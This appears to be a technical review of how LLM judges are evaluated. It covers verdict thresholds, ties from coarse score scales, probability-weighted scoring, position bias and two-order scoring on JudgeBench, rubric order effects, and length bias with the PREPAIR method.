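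*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can check individual steps of difficult maths solutions, found a pattern closer to a change in the threshold for accepting a step. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. Lowering the threshold for its own work would produce both results. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, called most steps correct regardless of which model wrote them.

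### The wording of the question and the form of the reply

Changing what a judge may reply can move its threshold. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) worked with a small verifier trained to list the passages in a text that the supplied evidence does not support. An empty list means it found no problem. They compared the list prompt with one that kept the same definitions and evidence but allowed only "true" or "false", using 1,026 texts from their development data, 715 of which contained an unsupported claim.

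With its usual list, the verifier flagged 94.69% of the faulty texts, and 94.03% of its flags were right. When it could only reply true or false, it flagged just 88.11% of the faulty texts, but 96.33% of its flags were right. From these figures one can work out the rates for acceptance:

| | Error list | True/false only |
|---|---|---|
| Sound texts accepted (hit rate) | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Faulty texts accepted (false acceptance rate) | 5.3% | 11.9% |
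| Balanced accuracy | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| d′ under the normal model | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The restricted format made the verifier more lenient but hardly changed its ability to separate sound texts from faulty ones. A reader who saw only the share of faulty texts caught would think the verifier had become much worse. The result comes from one model that had been trained on the list format, so another judge might become stricter instead. The restriction was necessary because when Gong and Chen asked for true or false but let the model write freely, 659 of the 1,026 replies were unusable.

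The wording of the question also affects the judgment. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5, about short moral stories in six languages. They worded each question in two opposite ways, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, and the share of replies that condemned an act rather than approving it shifted by about 22 percentage points on average between the two wordings.

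These stories have no answer key, and most correctness judges lean towards "yes" rather than "no", so the direction of the bias may not carry over. The method does carry over, because a researcher can ask both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" and average the two, which cancels a constant preference for either word. Negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" are best avoided. After them, the opening yes or no contradicted the rest of the model's own sentence in 31.3% of replies, if one reads "yes" as "it was wrong", compared with 3.3% after plain questions. A program that records only the first word would misread many replies to the negative questions, even though the judgment behind them was the same.

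### What a coarse scale costs

Asking for a score instead of a verdict lets the researcher compare answers without setting a threshold, but only if the scores differ. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had several replies, all with reference scores for quality. The table compares the scores GPT-5 gave replies separately, which took only about 20 values, with its direct comparisons of the same 7,000 pairs.

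| | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% | |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% | 5.9 points |
| Accuracy with ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% | 20.1 points |

The same judge and data thus give a format effect of either 6 or 20 points. The 6-point figure compares accuracy on different sets of pairs. Separate scoring is measured only on the roughly 40% of pairs where the two scores differ, while direct comparison is measured on nearly all pairs. The 20-point figure uses the same pairs for both formats but counts every tied score as a coin flip.

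The published figures suggest that most of the 20-point difference in this study comes from ties. Among pairs whose reference scores differed, GPT-5's separate scores tied on about 58%. Direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these ties, where a coin flip would be right on 50%, and this accounts for about 16 points. The other 4 points seem to come from the pairs that the scores did separate, where direct comparison must have been right about 84% of the time, against 75.2% for the scores.

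Whether the 6-point or the 20-point difference matters depends on how the system handles ties. A system that must return one of the two answers will pick at random when the scores tie, so its users would see the 20-point difference. If a person reviews every tie, the 6-point difference on untied pairs describes the automatic decisions, but that person would have to review six pairs in ten.

The two prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the number of replies they showed. The scoring prompt asked for a single whole number with no explanation, while the comparison prompt instructed GPT-5 not to declare a tie unless the replies were "truly indistinguishable". That instruction accounts for some of the fall in ties. The set also included 500 pairs in which one reply was deliberately bad, and these raised the accuracy of both formats. Still, GPT-5 could clearly detect differences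 in quality that its scores did not show. In direct comparison, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs of similar quality to 94.1% on pairs of very different quality, which would not happen if it were choosing arbitrarily to avoid a tie.

GPT-5 gives most replies to the same prompt one of the same few scores, and this is a larger problem than the scale having only 20 values. If all 20 values were equally common and scores were independent, only 5% of pairs would tie. Landesberg's own simulation also suggests that having only 20 values does little harm. He measures the usefulness of scores by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves, so 0% means no better than random and 100% means always choosing the best reply. At a fixed level of noise, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. He takes this as confirmation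 that 20 levels are a serious bottleneck, but a loss of 2.7 points seems too small for that.

### A good correlation can hide a poor choice

Across all prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Within a prompt, after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation was only 0.27. The higher figure partly reflects GPT-5's ability to recognise that some prompts get worse replies than others, which doesn't help it choose between replies to one prompt. When GPT-5 had to choose the best of four replies, recovery was 21.0%.

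Every other judge in the study showed the same difference. For GPT-5.2 the correlations were 0.87 and 0.70, with a recovery of 69.4%, and for Llama-3.3-70B they were 0.31 and 0.23, with a recovery of 18.6%. Easy material also inflated the overall correlation. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad replies, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the model was no better at telling similar replies apart.

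Whether pairwise comparison helps with four replies is less certain than it is with two. On 3,741 prompts, choosing the reply with the best record in the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. Very few of those prompts had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. When he ran all six comparisons on a smaller set, the scores came out ahead:

| Best of four replies | Prompts | Recovery from separate scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
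|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. But the GPT-5 test is hard to reconcile with the main study, where GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery of 21.0% instead of 79.8%. The test used only 40 prompts, so it is weak evidence for either format. The results do show that removing ties is not enough, because a judge that compares replies badly can do more harm than a tie.

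Landesberg's appendix on maths bears more directly on correctness than the chat data, because chatbot replies have no answer key. It uses 512 problems with 32 answers each, all objectively marked right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. These are closer together than in the chat data because 70% of the variation in correctness lay between answers to the same problem, compared with 19% of the variation in the quality of the chat replies. In a version with four answers per problem, separate scores tied on 37.0% of pairs and recovered 31.8% of the possible gain. Some of those ties were harmless, since two right answers should get the same score, but the recovery was poor even though there was no doubt about which answers were right.

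### Recovering detail that the written score leaves out

Rescaling the scores afterwards cannot help. Any rule that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order and any ties unchanged, so a remedy has to get new information from the judge. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges with such a rule, their overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each, does this. Suppose these were the probabilities behind the imaginary judge's two scores of 7 in the counting problem:

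| Attempt | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most probable score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (right) | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7 | 7.2 |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |

The two answers have the same most probable score, but B has the higher average score. Wang and colleagues compared these two ways of scoring across four models, two sets of preference data, and several prompts and formats. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

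When answers were scored separately, breaking ties accounted for nearly all of the gain from using a judge's average score instead of its most probable one. On RewardBench, one of the test sets, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and its average scores were higher for the preferred reply in 72% of those. Compared with a coin flip, that adds 3.7 points of accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Rounding GPT-4o's averages to whole numbers brought ties back and cut its gain to 1.2 points.

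A finer scale did not eliminate ties. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, the share of pairs whose most probable scores tied rose from 17% to 20%. For Llama, it fell from 35% to 24%.

Averaging over the probabilities of the possible scores helps less when the judge writes an explanation first, because the explanation largely determines the score. For GPT-4o, explaining first reduced the spread of the probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and the gain from averaging fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. Llama's accuracy using averages was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one. These models date from 2024 and their accuracy was measured against human preferences, so the figures may not hold for recent models that reason at length about a maths problem. For those models, explaining first may improve the judgment enough to outweigh the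 loss of detail in the scores.

When the probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can instead ask the judge for the score several times and average the results. Landesberg did this with five scores per reply on 500 prompts, and the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging often broke ties in favor of the wrong reply. He got most of that gain with fewer requests by asking again only about the top two replies, and only when their scores were close.

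### Accuracy on the pairs a judge decides

A yes/no verdict has only two levels, so preferences derived from such verdicts tie very often. A recent example is Euston, a model with 8 billion parameters that Cheng, Dai and Sun (*Euston*, 2026) trained to recognise false mathematical statements. They tested it on 200 true statements from research papers and 200 corrupted versions of them.

Their headline result for pairs is an accuracy of 84.1%. Euston judged each statement separately as true or false, rather than choosing between the two side by side, and a pair counted as decided only if the two verdicts differed. Euston decided 41% of the pairs and was correct on 84.1% of those. With half a point for each undecided pair, its accuracy on all 200 pairs was 64.0%.

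This is almost exactly its balanced accuracy of 63.75%, as expected for preferences derived from yes/no verdicts. Pairing the verdicts only lets the researcher leave out pairs in which both answers got the same verdict, and adds no new information.

Accuracy on decided pairs, where the judge gives the two answers different verdicts, can rise as the judge gets worse at yes/no checks. The unbiased judge with d′ = 1 decides 57.3% of pairs and is right about 83.4% of those. The lenient version of the same judge decides only 33.4% of pairs but is right about 86.2% of those, even though its accuracy on all pairs is 7 points lower. Cheng and colleagues warn that 84.1% is the easiest number in their report to over-claim. They also see it as a sign that Euston can detect when its verdicts are reliable. That may be true, but a judge without this ability would also do better on the pairs it decides.

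Some of Euston's improvement came from learning to reach a verdict at all. The model it was built from had a balanced accuracy of 29.5%, far below chance, because it ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 38% of statements, and each of these counted as an error. It was right on 47.6% of the statements it did judge, which is close to guessing. The authors attribute about 18 of the 34 points gained to reaching a verdict and about 16 to better judgment.

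Euston is biased towards answering "false", which it does for 79.0% of false statements but also for 51.5% of true ones. In one test, its score rose from 40.37% to 86.89% on an official benchmark that contains only corrupted statements. That is more than its improvement on the balanced set would suggest, because a model can raise its score on this benchmark just by answering "false" more often. Most statements in published mathematics are true. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the statements in a collection were false, only about 1.5% of those Euston flagged would really be false.

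## How much does the order of two answers change pairwise accuracy?

A judge that compares two answers doesn't need a threshold for calling an answer correct, but the order of the answers can affect its choice. Many judges lean towards the first or the second position in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. A judge with a strong lean can pick the same position whichever answer is in it, so its measured accuracy depends on where the researcher put the correct answer.

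### Bias and random flips

Position bias is only one reason a judge might change its verdict when the researcher swaps the answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, call these random changes flipping noise. They define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer (in their data, the one people preferred) comes first, minus its accuracy when the correct answer comes second. Random flips affect both orders equally, so they don't create a difference on their own.

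Random flips can hide part of a bias, though. If they reverse a share q of the verdicts in each order, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2q. For a judge with a true difference of 40 points that flips 10% of its verdicts, the measured difference is 32 points. Wei and colleagues correct for this by subtracting q from each measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2q.

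The direction of the changes also helps to separate bias from noise. A judge that changes its verdict after a swap has picked the same position both times, either first or second. Random flips produce both patterns equally often, while a constant lean toward one position produces mostly one pattern. If the judge always names a winner, the accuracy difference that Wei and colleagues use equals the share of pairs where the judge picks the first position twice minus the share where it picks the second position twice.

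### One judge under every scoring rule

Suppose the judge with d′ = 1 adds one unit of evidence to whichever answer comes first. The difference in evidence between the right and the wrong answer still has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge's accuracy is:

- correct answer first: Φ((1 + 1)/√2) = 92.1%
- correct answer second: Φ((1 − 1)/√2) = 50.0%

The judge with a lean toward one position averages 71.1% accuracy across the two orders, compared with 76.0% for the same judge without the lean. The average falls by only about 5 points because the lean adds 16 points in one order and subtracts 26 in the other.

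The judge's order-consistent accuracy also depends on how much its evidence changes between the two trials. If the evidence stays the same, the judge is right in both orders only when the correct answer leads by more than one unit, which happens in 50.0% of pairs. If each trial has its own independent noise, the judge is right in both orders in 0.921 × 0.500 = 46.1% of pairs. Real judges probably fall between these two cases.

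| What the researcher does with the two verdicts | Lean, same evidence | Lean, independent noise | No lean, same evidence | No lean, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages accuracy over both orders | 71.1% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Counts a disagreement as a tie, worth half | 71.1% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Counts a disagreement as an error | 50.0% | 46.1% | 76.0% | 57.8% |
| Drops disagreements | 86.4% | 92.1% | 76.0% | 91.0% |
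| *Share of pairs with a disagreement* | *42.1%* | *50.0%* | *0%* | *36.5%* |

The same judge can therefore score anywhere from 46% to 92%, depending on the scoring rule and the noise. Averaging over both orders always gives the same number as counting disagreements as half-point ties, because a judge that picks different answers in the two orders is right in exactly one of them. Both methods stop the result from depending on where the correct answers were placed, but neither restores the accuracy lost to the lean. If the correct answer came first in 70% of pairs, a single run would give this judge 79.5%, higher than the unbiased judge's score.

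Choosing the order at random for each pair gives the same accuracy on average as running both orders, with half as many calls. However, the estimate is noisier, and it doesn't show how often the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped.

Counting disagreements between the two orders as errors penalises random noise as well as bias. The judge with no lean toward either position falls from 76.0% to 57.8% just because its noise is independent in the two trials. That may be the right test for a system that needs reliable verdicts, but it is a poor measure of how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. Dropping disagreements rewards inconsistency, and the least consistent judge in the table scores highest under this method. Leaving out undecided pairs can similarly reward a worse yes/no judge.

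A researcher who can see the judge's probabilities can remove a constant lean entirely by averaging each answer's probability across the two orders and choosing the answer with the higher average. In the example, this restores the full 76.0% accuracy if the evidence stays the same in both orders. If the noise is independent between orders, accuracy rises to 84.1%, because the judge has in effect read each answer twice. A fair comparison would then also give the yes/no judge two readings.

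It is also possible to remove the lean afterwards if a paper reports the two accuracies separately. With p₁ for accuracy when the correct answer comes first and p₂ for accuracy when it comes second:

d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)]/√2  and  lean = [z(p₁) − z(p₂)]/√2

For 92.1% and 50.0%, both formulas give 1. This correction assumes the normal model and a constant lean, but no such correction is possible with only a single average or order-consistent score.

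### How large is the bias in real judges?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 models. The models compared answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts, and DevBench, which covers software development. The study has no answer key, so it measures whether judges are consistent rather than whether they are right. Its models are now old, but it measured randomness and order effects separately, using three metrics:

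- **Repetition stability** is the share of verdicts that match the judge's most common verdict when it reads the same prompt three times.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first position, to +1, for a judge that always picks the second.

The formula for preference fairness simplifies to the share of pairs in which the judge's inconsistency favours the second position, minus the share in which it favours the first. When the judge always names a winner, this equals the accuracy difference from Wei and colleagues with the sign reversed.

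A judge that chooses randomly with equal probability between two options would average a repetition stability of 0.75 over three trials, so the value of 0.85 that most of the capable judges exceeded is not especially stable. The chance that two repeats disagree is about twice the gap between repetition stability and 1. This estimate is used in the table to compare repeating a prompt with swapping the answers on MT-Bench.

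| Judge | Verdict changes on a repeat (approx.) | Verdict changes on a swap | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 24% | 12 points to first |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 1 point to second |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 12% | 25% | 2 points to second |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14% | 41% | 32 points to second |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | 4 points to first |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when given the same prompt again, but it did so in about a quarter of pairs when the answers swapped places, which is strong evidence that order affects its verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo also changed its verdict more often after a swap than on a repeat, but its changes favored the first position about as often as the second, so subtracting an average bias would not fix its verdicts.

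o1-mini was the only model in the study trained to reason at length before answering. Most of its disagreements after a swap could be random, since it also disagreed with itself on about 20% of repeats. The comparison is rough because the repeats covered only a sample of the prompts.

Position bias also varied between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost none on MT-Bench but favored the second answer by 22 points on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku's bias rose from 18 points on MT-Bench to 75 on DevBench, where it picked the same winner in both orders only 23% of the time. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one dataset and use that measurement to correct results on another.

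Adding a third answer made judges less consistent. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% with two answers to 68% with three, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%. Prompt length had little effect on position bias.

### Close answers and the effect of order

Shi and colleagues also report that position bias depends strongly on how much the answers differ in quality. Judges were much more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better than the other's.

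Part of this relationship follows from how the study measures quality. It uses a model's win rate according to the same judge rather than an outside rating, counts inconsistent verdicts as ties, and defines the quality gap as the win rate's distance from 50%. A model can therefore get a high win rate only if the judge picks it consistently. For example, a 90% win rate requires consistent verdicts in at least 80% of pairs. In general, consistency is at least twice the quality gap, so the two would rise together to some extent in any data.

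The conclusion is still probably correct, because signal detection theory predicts it. A lean toward one position can change the verdict only if the judge's evidence for the two answers is close. With a lean of one unit and the same evidence in both orders, the judge contradicts itself on 52% of pairs at d′ = 0, 42% at d′ = 1, 22% at d′ = 2 and 8% at d′ = 3. Position bias will therefore tend to do the most harm on difficult benchmarks, where the wrong answers look plausible.

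### Position bias in newer models

More recent measurements show that position bias persists, especially in small models. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses in both orders on 87 qualities, such as clarity and final-answer correctness. The two smallest judges, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, picked the second response about 80% of the time.

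The other 19 judges did better, with an average order consistency of 81% when asked which response had the more correct final answer, 79% for factual accuracy, and 63% for originality of phrasing. These figures may overstate the judges' consistency, because the researchers had already used Qwen3.5-27B to screen the collection for order-stable judgments. They also cover only verdicts about individual qualities, because the researchers collected overall verdicts in only one order.

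JudgeBench scores give indirect evidence of how often order changes reasoning models' verdicts, because the benchmark counts almost every disagreement between orders as an error. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting, so it gave opposite verdicts in at most 19% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, so its maximum is 27%. On the 42 coding pairs, o3-mini made no errors, so order reversed none of those verdicts.

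o3-mini's score also rose with the amount of reasoning, from 70.6% at the low setting to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. This could come from better evidence, less noise or a smaller lean, and the two-order score doesn't show which.

### JudgeBench's two-order rule

JudgeBench's 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers include 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues could only use questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time. They also removed cases where the automatic checker and a second model disagreed about whether an answer was correct, since these were usually formatting problems.

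When both answers come from one model, they have a similar style, and a judge can't score better just by preferring a particular model's text. The right and wrong answers also have nearly the same average length, 562 and 561 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a general preference for long answers helps little. But the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs but 44.8% on a second set of 270 pairs that it had written itself.

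Under the two-order rule, a judge can get credit if one of its two verdicts is a tie, but two opposite verdicts or two ties count as an error.

The paper's 50% baseline for guessing therefore suits only some kinds of guessing, as the first three rows of the table show:

| Judge | JudgeBench score | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin on every trial | 25% | 50% |
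| Picks a favourite at random and keeps it after the swap | 50% | 50% |
| d′ = 1 with a one-unit lean, same evidence | 50% | 71.1% |
| d′ = 1 with no lean, same evidence | 76.0% | 76.0% |

A score of 50% could therefore come from a judge with no ability or from one that picks the right answer 71% of the time. GPT-4o's 50.9% with the plain prompt is compatible with an order-averaged accuracy anywhere between 50.9% and 75.4%. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between judging answers to a question and solving it.

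Mistral-7B had the lowest scores. It picked the first answer in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.4%. With another prompt, which allowed ties, it declared a tie in 618 trials and scored 6.6%. These scores are far below 50% because the model gave the same reply in most trials, not because it preferred wrong answers.

The two-order rule also distorts comparisons between reward models, which score each answer separately, and judges that compare pairs. Tan and colleagues found that reward models generally did better. But swapping two answers can't change their separate scores, so the rule doesn't lower reward models' accuracy, and their chance level stays at 50%.

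Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, both based on Llama 3.1, show how much the scoring rule matters. The reward model, which scores each answer separately, reached 62.3% accuracy. The pairwise judge reached 53.4% when a pair counted as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Swapping the order reversed its verdict in 18.9% of pairs, and it never declared a tie, so it was right in one of the two orders for each of those pairs. Counting them as half correct raises its accuracy to 62.9%, slightly above the reward model's. The scoring rule therefore accounts for the entire 9-point difference, though this isn't a clean test of format because Skywork may have trained the two models differently.

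### Current scores on JudgeBench

The highest two-order score Tan and colleagues report is 80.9%, from o3-mini, which was released in early 2025. Cao and colleagues report results for newer models, but their table is easy to misread. It lists two figures joined by an arrow for each judge, such as 93.5 → 80.5 for Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The first number is the judge's ordinary accuracy. The second is its accuracy after the researchers replaced its overall verdict with a weighted combination of its verdicts on the 87 qualities. The two numbers don't compare the two orders. The researchers learned the weights from other JudgeBench pairs with known answers. On average, the replacement lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.2% to 70.9%, but it raised accuracy on most of the other datasets.

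The first figures are therefore the relevant ones:

| Judge | Accuracy in one order |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1% |

These scores still aren't directly comparable with o3-mini's, because each judge saw each pair in only one order. If the correct answer came first about as often as second, Kimi-K3's 93.5% would correspond to a two-order score between 87.0% and 93.5%. It would be 87.0% if every error came from a pair where the judge would have picked the correct answer in the other order.

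Even the lower figure is above 80.9%, so Kimi-K3 is probably a better judge than o3-mini was. But the test used only 154 pairs, so sampling error could move the lower figure by about 8 points in either direction. The pairs also differ from those Cao and colleagues used, which came from a pool of 617. That pool is too large to contain only the 350 GPT-4o pairs, so it probably also includes most of the 270 written by Claude.

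### Order effects with a single answer

Showing a judge one answer at a time prevents bias toward the first answer, but the judge can still be biased toward the score listed first in its prompt. Many scoring prompts contain a rubric that describes what each possible score means, so the judge has to choose from a list, much as it would in a multiple-choice test.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six recent models with five-point rubrics. They presented each rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores the answers deserved.

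When rating summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the score in the last position 31.4% of the time and the score in the first position 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. Since the favored position varies by model, listing the scores from high to low instead of low to high could make one judge give higher scores and another give lower ones.

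The bias also appeared with two, three and nine options, and for most judges it was strongest with two or nine. A two-option rubric closely resembles a yes/no check, so the order in which a prompt mentions "Correct" and "Incorrect" may also shift a judge's threshold. When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria (coherence before fluency, for example) also changes the scores.

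Rubric order should affect preferences derived from scores less than answer order affects pairwise comparisons. If both answers are scored with the same rubric, a constant bias shifts both scores in the same direction and mostly cancels when the researcher compares them. It doesn't cancel completely. Xu and colleagues found that changing the rubric's order changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, though some of these changes may only create or break ties for the top score.

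The remedy, similar to swapping two answers, is to score each answer with the rubric in several orders and average the results. This significantly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons against averaging ten scores from a single fixed order, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

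## Do length and other surface features mislead a judge more in pairs?

Researchers can average out the effect of position by swapping the two answers, but this doesn't remove the effect of length or tone, which are part of the answers themselves. A judge that favours the longer answer picks it in both orders, so its choices can look consistent even though they are based on length.

Several researchers argue that these surface features mislead a judge more when it sees two answers together. A judge that sees a 300-word answer on its own has only the question to compare it with. If it also sees a 100-word answer, it can notice the difference in length much more easily than a faulty step in either argument. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, compare the judge to an interviewer who is hiring a research engineer and picks the more fluent speaker over the candidate with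 better technical skills. They cite psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by considering only part of the information.

### How a length preference changes accuracy

Suppose a judge adds b units of evidence to the longer of two answers. Its accuracy then depends on which answer gets the bonus:

- correct answer longer: Φ((d′ + b)/√2)
- wrong answer longer: Φ((d′ − b)/√2)

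The same judge may also favour length when it scores answers separately. The table assumes a judge with d′ = 1 for which length is worth one unit in pairs, but only a quarter of a unit in preferences derived from separate scores. Without a length preference, this judge would get 76.0% in every row.

| Pairs in which the correct answer is longer | Pairwise accuracy | Derived-preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
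| 100% | 92.1% | 81.2% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 71.1% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 58.4% | 72.4% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 70.2% |

In pairs, the preference for longer answers has the same effect as a one-unit lean towards one position. Derived preferences shift in the same direction, but less. Pairwise judgments are more accurate than derived preferences when the correct answer is longer in more than about 65% of cases, and less accurate otherwise, although the judge's ability to tell right from wrong is the same throughout. Balancing the lengths across a dataset, like balancing the order, doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the preference.

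A researcher can check whether a judge favors longer replies by comparing its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer reply with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Wei and colleagues describe this measure, which comes from Saito and colleagues. Unlike swapping the positions of two replies, it compares different pairs, so a gap in accuracy may arise because the pairs with a shorter winner are harder.

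### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

Jeong and colleagues compared the formats on two datasets. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one reply follows the instruction and the other reads well but doesn't. Their MT-Bench data are 1,131 human votes on ordinary chatbot replies.

| Judge | Adversarial pairs, separate scores | Adversarial pairs, direct comparison | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, direct comparison |
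|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Every judge did worse with direct comparison on the adversarial pairs but better with it on MT-Bench. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have favored the polished but wrong replies. The loss from comparing directly shrank as the judges improved, from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points, or only six pairs, for GPT-4o.

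Jeong and colleagues conclude that a second answer gives the judge useful context on ordinary pairs but brings out its biases on adversarial ones. The additive model allows a simpler explanation, in which the judge need not learn anything from the context. If people also tend to prefer longer or more polished replies, a judge that gives these features more weight in pairs will agree with people more often on MT-Bench and do worse on the adversarial set.

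Jeong and colleagues also turned the judges' separate scores into verdicts differently on the two datasets. On the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores on a five-point scale, weighting each by its probability, which leaves few ties. On MT-Bench, where people could vote for a tie, the researchers used the plain ratings and counted two equal ratings as a tie. That verdict was wrong whenever people had picked a winner. This probably explains why GPT-4o, the best judge on the adversarial pairs, was 9 points behind GPT-4o-mini when both gave separate scores on MT-Bench.

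A third dataset helps separate the effect of ties from the other explanations. Jeong and colleagues used the weighted averages again on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, none of which had a tie as the right answer. Direct comparison still did better, by 12 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 7 for GPT-4, and 4 for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's advantage on MT-Bench had been 17 points. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough, but ties seem to account for some of the MT-Bench advantage and not all of it. The reversal between ordinary and adversarial pairs looks real, but these results can't show whether it comes from useful context or from a bias toward length that judges share with people.

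### When the judge has already named the flaw

To see why the judges failed, two of the researchers read explanations for 100 adversarial pairs that one judge, apparently GPT-3.5-Turbo, got wrong. In 64 of these pairs, the explanation accurately described a weakness of the bad reply, but the judge still chose it. So the judge may have had the evidence it needed but given it too little weight.

That is a fair reading, but the prompt had asked the judge to list strengths and weaknesses of both replies. A judge that lists several complaints about every reply will often include the real flaw without treating it as decisive. The count would be easier to interpret next to the same count for pairs the judge got right.

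Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy, PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each answer in its own prompt, without seeing the other. The judge then receives both answers and both analyses in a final prompt and chooses between the answers. As a control, the researchers had the judge write the same kind of individual analyses with both answers in view.

| Judge (adversarial pairs) | Direct comparison | Analyses written with both answers in view | Analyses written separately |
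|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The control is the best evidence in the paper for the proposed mechanism. Asking GPT-4o-mini for individual analyses did little until it wrote them separately, which raised its accuracy by more than 9 points. Seeing the other answer must therefore have changed what the judge wrote about each one, or how useful the analysis was afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One reply describes a robotic vacuum cleaner and the other lists nine applications. GPT-3.5-Turbo praised the list for its breadth when it saw both replies, but when it saw the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction had asked for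 a single example.

Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges. This figure is relative, and the average gain in accuracy is about 11 percentage points. Both averages include Llama 3.1 8B, for which the paper gives two different accuracies for direct comparison, 48.6% and 61.4%. Without Llama, the average gain is about 9 points, and GPT-4o's gain comes from judging one more pair correctly.

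The remedy requires an extra call for each answer, though a system that compares one answer with many others can reuse the analysis of that answer. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1% and GPT-4's from 67.9% to 65.3%, while that of the other two judges hardly changed. If people partly reward length, a judge that is less influenced by length will agree with them less.

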